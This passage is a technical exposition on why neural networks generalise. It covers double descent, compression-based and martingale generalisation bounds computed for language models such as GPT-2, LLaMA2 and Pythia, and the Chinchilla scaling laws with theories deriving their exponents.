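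If the irrelevant inputs follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error on new examples is $1.01 \times 98/(99-d)$ for $d$ from 1 to 98, infinite for $d$ from 99 to 101, and very nearly $1.01 \times (d-2)/(d-101)$ for $d$ of 102 or more.

| Inputs used | Expected squared error, training | Expected squared error, new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
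| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 99.0 |
| 102 | 0 | 101 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.02 |

In the first part of the table, the error on new examples follows the classical U-shape. It peaks where the number of weights roughly equals the number of training examples, then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), although physicists had described it by 1989.

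Near the peak, the weights have to satisfy about 100 equations and have almost no freedom left. Some of the equations are nearly identical but contain slightly different noise, so fitting them all requires very large weights. With 10,000 inputs, each example has a long list of irrelevant input values that is almost unrelated to any other example's list. The weights can use these values to fit the noise in each training example. A new example has different irrelevant values, so the fitted noise barely affects its prediction. This is called benign overfitting, because the model fits all the noise but its error is only 2% above the minimum.

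The result depends on the irrelevant inputs being small. If their standard deviation were 1, the smallest weights would spread the real signal thinly across them, and the error with 10,000 inputs would be about 9.9, hardly better than ignoring all the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

### Whether the older theory already explains these results

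Zhang and colleagues concluded that the traditional measures of complexity could not explain why large networks generalise. The classical theorems are still true, although many researchers took this conclusion to mean that deep learning had broken the theory. Under these theorems, a simple class is enough to guarantee generalisation, but networks generalise without meeting that condition. The theory therefore doesn't explain the most successful cases, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation six years after the experiment.

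Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because much simpler models behave the same way. One example is a degree-150 polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that doubles with every degree. It fits smooth data with a smooth curve, but can also fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes, which long predate modern deep learning, can fit partly random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still classify new images reasonably well. Wilson says these models share a soft inductive bias, meaning that they can represent almost any function but are biased towards simple ones among those that fit the data.

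*Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) argues, however, that the linear models that are easiest to analyse do not reproduce the full pattern seen in networks.

Wilson's other argument is that a suitable bound has existed for decades. The finite-class bound gives every function an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$, but the shares can differ. Before seeing the data, assign each function a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow that function a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then permits a gap $t_h$ with $e^{-2nt_h^2} = P(h)\,\delta$. The failure probabilities still add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

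$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

Equal weights of $1/|\mathcal H|$ give the earlier bound. When the weights are unequal, the bound depends on the weight of the function that training produced rather than on the size of the class, which can even be infinite as long as its members can be listed. The weights don't need to be correct, since poorly chosen ones only make the bound looser.

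A natural choice gives more weight to simpler functions. If a function takes $C$ bits to write down, its weight can be about $2^{-C}$, which makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ about $0.69\,C$. The ideal value of $C$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Nobody can compute this in general, but the size of a compressed model file gives an upper limit. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used this approach to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

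PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution $Q$ over functions. Apart from small terms, they replace $\ln(1/P(h))$ with the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$. If 1,000 functions have equal probability under $P$ and work equally well, choosing among them uniformly at random reduces this term by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, because no single function has to be specified.

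The weighted bound can differ between real and random labels. A function that fits random labels in ten classes must encode those labels, which takes on average at least $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats per label. The square root in the bound is then at least about $\sqrt{2.30/2} = 1.07$, so the guarantee is vacuous, as it should be. A function that fits real labels can be much more compressible.

This approach works less well with noisy labels. Suppose a random label replaces each true label with probability 0.2. Fitting all the labels then takes at least 0.87 nats per example on average, so the bound is at least about 0.66, although the lowest possible error rate on such labels is 0.18. The bound counts all the information needed to store the noise, even when the noise does no harm. Nagarajan and Kolter similarly report that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous for their linear classifier. Their argument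 also covers bounds that vary by function, such as the weighted bound. Wilson's claim that these bounds describe benign overfitting is therefore too strong when there is substantial noise to fit.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the explanation itself. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a class to a small generalisation gap, whatever the data are like. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of a single function, and that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. The weighted bound is tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which depends on the data. Wilson replies to the point about language that changing the programming language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translating program, typically a few kilobytes. This is negligible beside terabytes of training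 data, but not for CIFAR-10, where an extra 10 kilobytes would by itself make the bound at least 0.74.

Once someone has compressed a trained network and found it small, the guarantee on its generalisation holds without any assumption that the world is simple. But the guarantee does not explain why a small network could fit real photographs or text, or why training found it.

Much of the dispute about exact fitting matters less for language models. Wilson notes that many of them are not overparameterised, and a model trained only once on most of its text doesn't reach zero training loss. The weighted bound is more relevant because researchers have adapted it to next-token prediction and computed it for real models.

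Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem biased towards more compressible solutions, and says that research into how scale affects this bias is at an early stage. He also finds it unclear why neural networks are so efficient at learning representations that place similar inputs close together. He says the features that set neural networks apart from older models include the unusual breadth of their in-context learning and the fact that separately trained networks are often connected by paths of parameters along which the training loss stays close to zero.

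## Generalisation bounds computed for language models

Wilson co-authored three papers, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, that do this for the weighted bound. All three depend on encoding a trained model in few bits.

### From a compressed model to a guarantee

After training, researchers round each parameter to one of a few permitted values, a step known as quantisation, and pack the rounded values into a file of $C$ bits. For a loss that varies over a range of at most $\Delta$, and $m$ independent examples, the weighted bound with weights of about $2^{-C}$ becomes

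$$R \le \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{0.69\,C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

leaving out a small term for the length of the file. Here $R$ and $\hat R$ belong to the rounded model. Coarser rounding makes $C$ smaller but usually raises $\hat R$, so researchers look for the rounding that gives the lowest total.

Compressing a model is different from using a model to compress text. Arithmetic coding stores a token in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the model gave it, so the size of the stored text is about the model's total loss. The recipient also needs the model, which adds $C$ bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 design with a loss of 4.35 bits per token on OpenWebText, a collection of 9 billion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, the model adds 0.22 bits per token, for a total of about 4.6. Naming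 each token directly takes 15.6 bits, so the model compresses the text more than threefold. The paper's bound on the same model's loss is 70.76 bits per token, far worse than guessing. The model's size adds little to the stored text because it is divided among 9 billion tokens, but the bound depends on the number of independent examples, which can be much smaller.

### Parameters per document and per token

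Whether a language model is overparameterised depends on whether documents or tokens count as the training examples. Finzi and colleagues note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. But compute-optimal training, which divides a computing budget between model size and data to minimise the loss, uses about one parameter for every 20 tokens. A compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters trains on 200 billion tokens. If the documents average 5,000 tokens, there are 40 million documents, and the model has 250 parameters for each one.

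At 16 bits per parameter, the model's parameters take up 4,000 bits per training document, and the square root in the bound is about 37. If tokens are the examples instead, the parameters take up 0.8 bits per token, and the square root is 0.53. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the compute-optimal amount, which lowers the per-token figures further. However, Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, and the tokens in a document are not independent.

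### Documents as data points

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, keeps the independence assumption by treating each document as one example, scored by its average loss per token.

The bound also needs a finite range $\Delta$, but the loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability as close to zero as it likes. Prediction smoothing fixes this by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

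$$q_{\text{smooth}}(v \mid x) = (1-\alpha)\,q(v \mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $V = 50{,}000$, no token has a probability below 0.000002, so the loss never exceeds 13.1 nats. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats.

OpenWebText contains about 8 million documents. With $\Delta$ at 13 nats, keeping the square-root term below 2 nats requires a file of at most 68 kilobytes, or less than one bit for every 200 parameters. Rounding alone can't make the file this small, so Lotfi's team changed how they trained the model. A random seed, which takes only a few bits, generates the initial parameters. Training can change a weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, and a fixed random formula computes the entries of those matrices from one short list of numbers. Only this list has to go into the file. The researchers call the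 method SubLoRA.

The resulting bound was 8.40 nats per token, against 10.83 for guessing. (Both papers led by Lotfi report bits, converted here to nats.) It was the first non-vacuous bound for a pretrained language model, and it applies to new documents from the same source. But it covers the compressed model, which performed too poorly to be of practical use. That model's loss on held-out text was 7.29 nats, compared with 3.01 for the same architecture trained normally, and its output was often ungrammatical.

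When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse. The VC bound would not have changed, because it does not depend on the content of the data. The researchers also argue that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is thin. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters improved on the smallest model's bound by only 0.01 to 0.12 nats, and two of them had slightly worse bounds on the rate of wrong top guesses. The researchers tuned their settings thoroughly only for the smallest model, so better bounds for the larger ones may be possible.

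### Tokens as data points

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the independence assumption with a martingale. A martingale is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are an example, even if the gambler chooses each stake based on earlier results.

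To apply this to text, fix a function $h$ and let $L_i$ be its loss on the $i$-th token. Define

$$Z_i = \mathbb E[L_i \mid x_{<i}] - L_i,$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the prefix. The first term is the expected loss if the next token is drawn afresh from the true probabilities, and the second is the loss on the token that actually came next. Given the prefix, $Z_i$ has an expected value of zero, so the running total of the $Z_i$ is a martingale, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality then limits the average of $D$ such terms in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality limits an average of independent ones:

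$$\Pr\Big[\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D} Z_i > t\Big] \le e^{-2Dt^2/\Delta^2}.$$

Dividing the failure probability among all possible functions, as in the weighted bound, gives

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb E[L_i \mid x_{<i}] \;\le\; \hat R + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2D}}.$$

For OpenWebText, the denominator rises from 8 million documents to 9 billion tokens, which makes the square root about 34 times smaller for the same file. This reduction let the researchers use publicly available models and only round their parameters. They evaluated Meta's LLaMA2 models, at two bits per parameter, on Amber, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the LLaMA2 models were trained on, but the bound doesn't require the evaluation text to be part of the training data.

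| Model | Example | Bound on loss (nats) | Guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M parameters, normal training | document | 49.05 | 10.83 |
| GPT-2 design, 124M, SubLoRA | document | 8.40 | 10.83 |
| GPT-2, 124M, rounded | token | 5.27 | 10.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits | token | 2.97 | 10.38 |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits | token | 3.13 | 10.38 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits | token | 4.43 | 10.38 |

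These models write fluent text, unlike the SubLoRA model. But the largest LLaMA2 model has the worst bound of the three, even though larger models in the family have lower training losses, because the model's file grows with the model while the Amber dataset stays the same size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the square-root term in the bound is about 0.20, and multiplying it by a range of 13 nats adds roughly 2.6 nats to the bound.

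Such loose bounds might reflect only simple statistics, like which word tends to follow which. To check, Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for tables of counts that use only the last few tokens, and for versions of GPT-2 with the same restriction.

| Tokens of context | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound for GPT-2 (nats) | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Bound for counting (nats) | 7.8 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 15.5 | – |

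Counting does better with one token of context or none, but its tables soon become too large as the context grows. The GPT-2 bound therefore reflects more than the frequencies of token pairs. But it improves by only 0.2 nats between 4 and 1,024 tokens of context, so it certifies very little about the use of long passages.

### A bound that uses the variance

Azuma's inequality depends on the full range of the loss, even if losses near the maximum are rare. David Freedman's 1975 inequality gives tighter bounds when the variance is small, but the variance here depends on the unknown true next-token probabilities. Finzi and colleagues derived a version computable from the model and the text. It compares the loss on each token with the loss expected at that position under the model's own probabilities.

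For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $b$ bits per parameter after rounding, their bound is

$$R_{\text{rounded, smoothed}} \;\le\; \hat R + \mathcal C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} + \sqrt{2\,\mathcal C} + (\hat R_{\text{rounded}} - \hat R), \qquad \mathcal C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2.$$

The left side is the token-level risk from the previous bound, and $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model. $\mathcal C$ is the size of the file in nats per training token, leaving out a negligible term for the failure probability. $\Sigma$ measures how far the losses spread around their expected values under the model.

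Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary size $V$ of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and one parameter per 20 tokens. This gives $\mathcal C = 3 \times 0.693/20 = 0.104$. They round $\mathcal C$ to 1/9 and $\ln V$ to 11.

| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal C\ln V$ | size of the file, multiplied by the loss from guessing | 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ | spread of the losses, with $\Sigma$ about 0.1 | 0.03 |
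| $\sqrt{2\,\mathcal C}$ | smoothing | 0.47 |
| $\hat R_{\text{rounded}} - \hat R$ | extra training loss from rounding | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.82 |

A model with a training loss of 2 nats is therefore guaranteed a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for guessing. With the same file, Azuma's inequality would add about 3 nats for the file alone. The bound improves mainly because its first term grows with $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, and $\mathcal C$ is well below 1.

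The bound is still much larger than the gaps that developers measure. For a fixed model, the same martingale argument uses a held-out set of a million tokens to bound the loss on fresh draws of its next tokens to within 0.02 nats, because it doesn't have to account for a search through possible models. The compression bound is useful because it derives a limit from the training data and the size of the model, and so offers a partial explanation of why the measured gap is small.

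Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The training text and snapshots from during training are public, so they could pick snapshots taken after 20 training tokens per parameter. They rounded the parameters to 4 bits and required the bound to hold with 99% confidence. They left out the largest model because the rounding failed on it.

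The bound fell as the models grew, mostly because the training loss fell. At a fixed 4 bits, the file and smoothing terms added up to about 2.0 nats for every model, and only the smaller terms shrank. The spread followed $\Sigma \approx 0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$, so its contribution to the bound dropped from about 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.14 at a billion.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons to expect the file term to shrink as well. The first is that larger models tolerate coarser rounding, so $b$ can be lower, although the effect was weak with the rounding method they used. The second comes from an estimate of how much information training transfers from the text to the model. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each piece of text with the current model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it in the same way.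 At the end, the receiver has the whole text and the trained model, and the total length of the messages equals the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model.

If the reducible part of the loss falls as $B k^{-\beta}$ after $k$ tokens, this estimate is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(Bk^{-\beta} - BD^{-\beta}\big) \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,D^{1-\beta}.$$

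With a fitted $\beta$ of 0.37, ten times as much data brings about 4.3 times as much information, so the information per token falls by a factor of 2.3. For the Pythia models, this estimate gives worse bounds than counting parameters. If the trend continues, it would start to give better bounds at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes the shape of the loss curve, so it does not explain why the models contain so little information.

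### What the token-level guarantee covers

The martingale bounds apply to an unusual kind of new data, in which every prefix comes from the training text and only the token after it is new. For example, if a training document contains "The food was delicious", the token after "The food was" might be redrawn as "expensive". The prefix at the next position is still the original "The food was delicious".

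The theorem does not exclude a model that predicts normally on its training documents but does no better than guessing on nearly every new one. Suppose a model stores a 40-bit fingerprint of the first 50 tokens of every training document. After reading 50 tokens of any text, it checks for a matching fingerprint. If it finds one, it predicts normally; otherwise, it gives all tokens equal probability. For documents of 5,000 tokens, the fingerprints add only 0.008 bits per token to the file and less than 0.1 nats to the bound. There is no reason to think ordinary training produces such a model, and a held-out test would expose it immediately.

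Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that the quantity is still informative. Many prefixes have a wide range of plausible next tokens, so a model can't do well on fresh draws just by repeating the one it saw. They also estimated the quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak support, because almost any measure that improves steadily with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy across the four models.

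The guarantee suits some uses, such as antibody design, better than others. Biologists often start from a known antibody sequence and change individual amino acids, so they need predictions for prefixes from the training data. For a 94-million-parameter model trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.12 nats, compared with 3.37 for guessing.

The guarantee also applies to the rounded and smoothed model, not the original. In the example from Finzi and colleagues, the smoothing weight $\alpha$ is about 0.1, so text generated from the smoothed model would contain, on average, one token in ten picked at random from the whole vocabulary. They add that the link between good token-level predictions and good complete sequences still needs to be understood, and that a bound on the quality of generated text may matter more than one on the loss.

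### Bounds for new sequences

A bound that also covers new prefixes requires an assumption about how text varies from one sample to another. *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction* (Yüksel and Flammarion, 2025) studies Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. The error on the training sequence falls at the best possible rate as the number of tokens grows, but the error on new sequences has an extra term that depends on mixing, which is how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades.

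Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, assume that sequences are independent and that the dependence between tokens in a sequence fades exponentially with distance. They bound the excess risk, which is the risk of the learned function minus the lowest risk in the class. For $S$ sequences of $T$ tokens and a transformer with $N$ parameters, Li and colleagues obtain a bound that behaves like

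$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{ST}} + \sqrt{\frac1S} + \sqrt{\frac1T} + \text{differences between the sequences' distributions},$$

leaving out constants and factors that depend on the network's shape. The first term again compares parameters with tokens. The third never shrinks if the sequences stay the same length, however many there are. This looks like a limitation of the proof, because treating each independent sequence as one example gives a gap that goes to zero as $S$ grows.

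To support the bound, Li and colleagues trained small models on Chinese text. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on test sequences was 3.17 with half the data, 1.95 with three quarters and 1.49 with all of it. They also varied the length of the training sequences. When the test length matched the training length, perplexity was between 1.08 and 1.49 and did not fall steadily as sequences got longer. Longer training sequences appeared to help much more when the test sequences were 512 tokens long. A model trained on sequences of 64 tokens then had a perplexity of 316,024, against 1.49 for a model trained on the full length. Guessing uniformly among the 6,400 tokens of the vocabulary would give a perplexity of only 6,400. The short-sequence model was failing at positions that did not occur in its training data, so this test violates the bound's assumption that training and test data come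 from the same source.

Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, replace the size of the model with the mutual information $I$ between the training data and the learned parameters, which measures how much the parameters reveal about the data. For new sequences from a Markov process, the expected gap is at most

$$\big(2B(1+2k) + \ln V\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,I}{2ST}}.$$

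Here $B$ limits the size of the scores that the model turns into probabilities, $k$ is the context length, and $\tau$ is larger when the process depends on its past for longer. The factor of $k$ appears because changing one token can affect the next $k$ predictions. With $B = 10$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the factor in front is about 40,000. For the bound to beat guessing, the parameters would have to retain less than about $10^{-7}$ nats per training token, whereas the 3-bit file in the earlier example has 0.1. A refined version removes the factor of $k$, but it measures how long the process takes to stop depending on a whole context of $k$ tokens, which is at least $k$ steps. Kong and colleagues also bound the loss on new documents in terms of the number and length of the training documents, but only for text that follows their own statistical model.

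Kavian and colleagues also measured the effect of context length. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, longer contexts lowered both the training loss and the test loss, but the training loss fell more, so the gap between them widened. The same happened at first on ETTh2, a set of hourly measurements from electrical transformers, but forecasts on new data stopped improving once the context covered about 24 hours.

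## Why the loss falls as a power of data and model size

Generalisation bounds limit how far the loss on new text can exceed the training loss, but a developer deciding how large a model to build also needs to know how low the loss will be. Developers estimate this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate the loss to model size, data or computation and are fitted to the results of many training runs. The formulas are accurate enough to plan expensive runs, but researchers have not agreed on why they take the form they do.

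### The Chinchilla formula

An early scaling law, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), made the loss a power of the amount of computation, with an exponent of about 0.052 and no lower limit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

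$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, so it should equal the entropy of text. The second term is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained network has because it has only $N$ parameters. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

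The third term is distinct from the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test loss, and can be large even when that gap is close to zero. When training passes over the text once, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and a shortage of data raises both.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published constants did not fit the data. They recovered 245 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original figures, excluded five outliers and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team had rounded $\beta$ too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

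Chinchilla, the model the formula is named after, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is $1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974$ nats per token.

| Change to Chinchilla | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.974 |
| Twice the data | 1.957 |
| Twice the parameters | 1.956 |
| Twice the data and twice the parameters | 1.940 |
| Ten times the data | 1.931 |
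| Unlimited data | 1.899 |

Doubling the data reduces the third term by 22% but the total loss by less than 1%. Halving the third term would take 6.7 times as much data. Even so, the reduction of 0.017 nats per token from doubling the data makes the probability that the model assigns to a typical 1,000-token document about 20 million times higher.

Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the formula can be used to work out how best to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Under the corrected constants, the best use of ten times the budget is a model 3.3 times larger trained on 3.1 times as much data. The 2020 paper recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Gopher used a similar amount of computation but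 had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice was robust to changes in the analysis.

The constants are less certain. Refitting the same kind of data moved $E$, the supposed entropy of text, from 1.69 to 1.82. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about the formula, the training runs and the fitting method can change a study's conclusions. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) object that the two-variable formula has little theoretical support and often fits worse than other methods. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative formula that had smaller errors in most of the paper's own tests. On one collection of runs, the alternative's error in extrapolating to larger models was about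 a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

### Why classical theory gives different exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues compared their fitted exponents with two classical rates. For networks with one hidden layer, theory suggests the model-size term should shrink as $N^{-1/2}$. For training by small steps on random examples, the data term can shrink no faster than $D^{-1/2}$ in the worst case. Both fitted exponents are below a half, so each term shrinks more slowly than its classical rate.

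Other classical results predict that the loss falls either too slowly or too quickly. The bound for arbitrary smooth functions, which is subject to the curse of dimensionality, implies an error of about $N^{-r/d}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ inputs and $r = 2$, the exponent is 0.002, and doubling the number of parameters would reduce the error by only 0.14%. For a learner that estimates a fixed table of probabilities by counting, the excess loss falls much faster, as $1/D$, once it has enough data.

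Each of these rates applies to a particular class of functions and method of learning, and none is based on measurements of text. A worst-case theorem has to hold for the least favourable data its assumptions allow, so it can't supply an exponent that depends on how English or computer code is distributed.

### Dimension, spectrum and skills

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) states that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model trained on natural text. Several theories had explained why a power law might appear, though.

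Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that data which seem to have thousands of dimensions lie near a surface with only $d$ of them, called the intrinsic dimension. A network with $N$ parameters can divide this surface into about $N$ patches, each of width $N^{-1/d}$. If the network is roughly linear on each patch, its error there is proportional to the width squared. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, which gives

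$$L \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

An exponent of 0.35 would imply an intrinsic dimension of about 11. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them vary $d$. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the account to the amount of data. It also reports that merging classes into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that the exponent depends on the inputs rather than the labels. The surface is harder to find for text because tokens are discrete. Researchers have to measure its dimension inside a network's representation, and the result may depend on the network.

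Kernel theories start from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. A kernel splits into components of decreasing strength, called its spectrum, and a kernel method needs more examples to learn the weaker components. Suppose the $k$-th component accounts for a share of the target proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, and $D$ examples are enough to learn the first $D$ components. The remaining error is the sum of the shares not yet learned, which is proportional to $D^{-a}$.

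This calculation applies to very wide networks trained so that their internal features hardly change. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it accurately predicts the test error of such networks. But real networks learn new features as they train, and the calculation then often overestimates how many examples they need. Cagnetta and colleagues consider it of limited use for language models, which learn features of syntax and meaning.

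Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn discrete skills, starting with those the text requires most often. One skill might be closing a bracket, and another might be naming the capital of Peru. If the text requires the $k$-th most common skill at a fraction of positions proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, a model that has learned the first $n$ skills still has extra loss from the others, proportional to $n^{-a}$. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the model-size exponent is $a$. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the $k$-th skill requires a data set of size proportional to $k^{1+a}$, and the data exponent is $a/(1+a)$.

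Mathematicians have proved versions of this for artificial problems in which the skills exist by construction, such as a mixture of parity puzzles that occur with different frequencies. For text, the corrected Chinchilla fit gives a model-size exponent of 0.348, from which the simplest version predicts a data exponent of $0.348/1.348 = 0.258$. The fitted data exponent is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The idea could still hold if rare skills take fewer examples or more parameters than common ones, but it would then need those amounts as further inputs.

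### Deriving the exponent from measurements of text

Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart base their prediction on how much of the preceding text a model can use. With little data, a model can learn that certain words tend to follow one another directly. The influence of a word 30 tokens earlier is fainter, and a model needs more data to distinguish it from chance. More data therefore lets the model use text from further back, which lowers the loss.

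They begin with the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$ tokens, $H_n$. This falls as $n$ grows, towards a limit $H_\infty$, and they assume that it does so as a power law:

$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

They then measure how strongly tokens $n$ places apart are correlated. For every pair of vocabulary items $\mu$ and $\nu$, they compute

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n) = \Pr[X_i=\mu,\,X_{i+n}=\nu] - \Pr[X_i=\mu]\,\Pr[X_{i+n}=\nu],$$

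which is zero if the two positions are independent. The overall strength is the largest singular value of this table, written $\|C(n)\|$, and it also falls roughly as a power:

$$\|C(n)\| \propto n^{-\beta}.$$

This $\beta$ describes the text and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the Chinchilla formula.

Anyone who estimates these correlations from $P$ training tokens gets random errors of about $1/\sqrt P$. A correlation at distance $n$ is detectable only if it exceeds the errors, so $n^{-\beta}$ must be larger than a constant times $P^{-1/2}$. Solving for $n$ gives the longest usable distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the prediction time horizon:

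$$n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The last step assumes that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within the horizon and gains nothing from tokens beyond it. Its loss is then close to $H_{n^*(P)}$. Substituting the horizon into the entropy law gives

$$\mathcal L(P) - H_\infty \propto \big(P^{1/(2\beta)}\big)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_D = \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

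If learning within the horizon is slow and the excess loss there falls only as $P^{-\delta}$, the exponent becomes the smaller of $\delta$ and $\gamma/(2\beta)$. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and kernel methods to learn this slowly.

They tested the formula on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They got $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting can't give $H_n$, because long prefixes do not repeat, so they estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models at each prefix length. For this they used only lengths short enough that more data had almost stopped lowering the loss. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of text, each large enough that its size didn't limit the loss.

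| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$, decay of entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| $\beta$, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, 5 smallest data sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted exponent, 8 smallest data sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Fitted exponent, 12 smallest data sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

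On TinyStories, the theory predicts that ten times as much data makes the horizon 3.7 times longer and cuts the excess loss by 35%. The fitted exponent gradually falls as larger data sets are included in the fit. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this, because the horizon eventually reaches the longest prefix the model can take as input.

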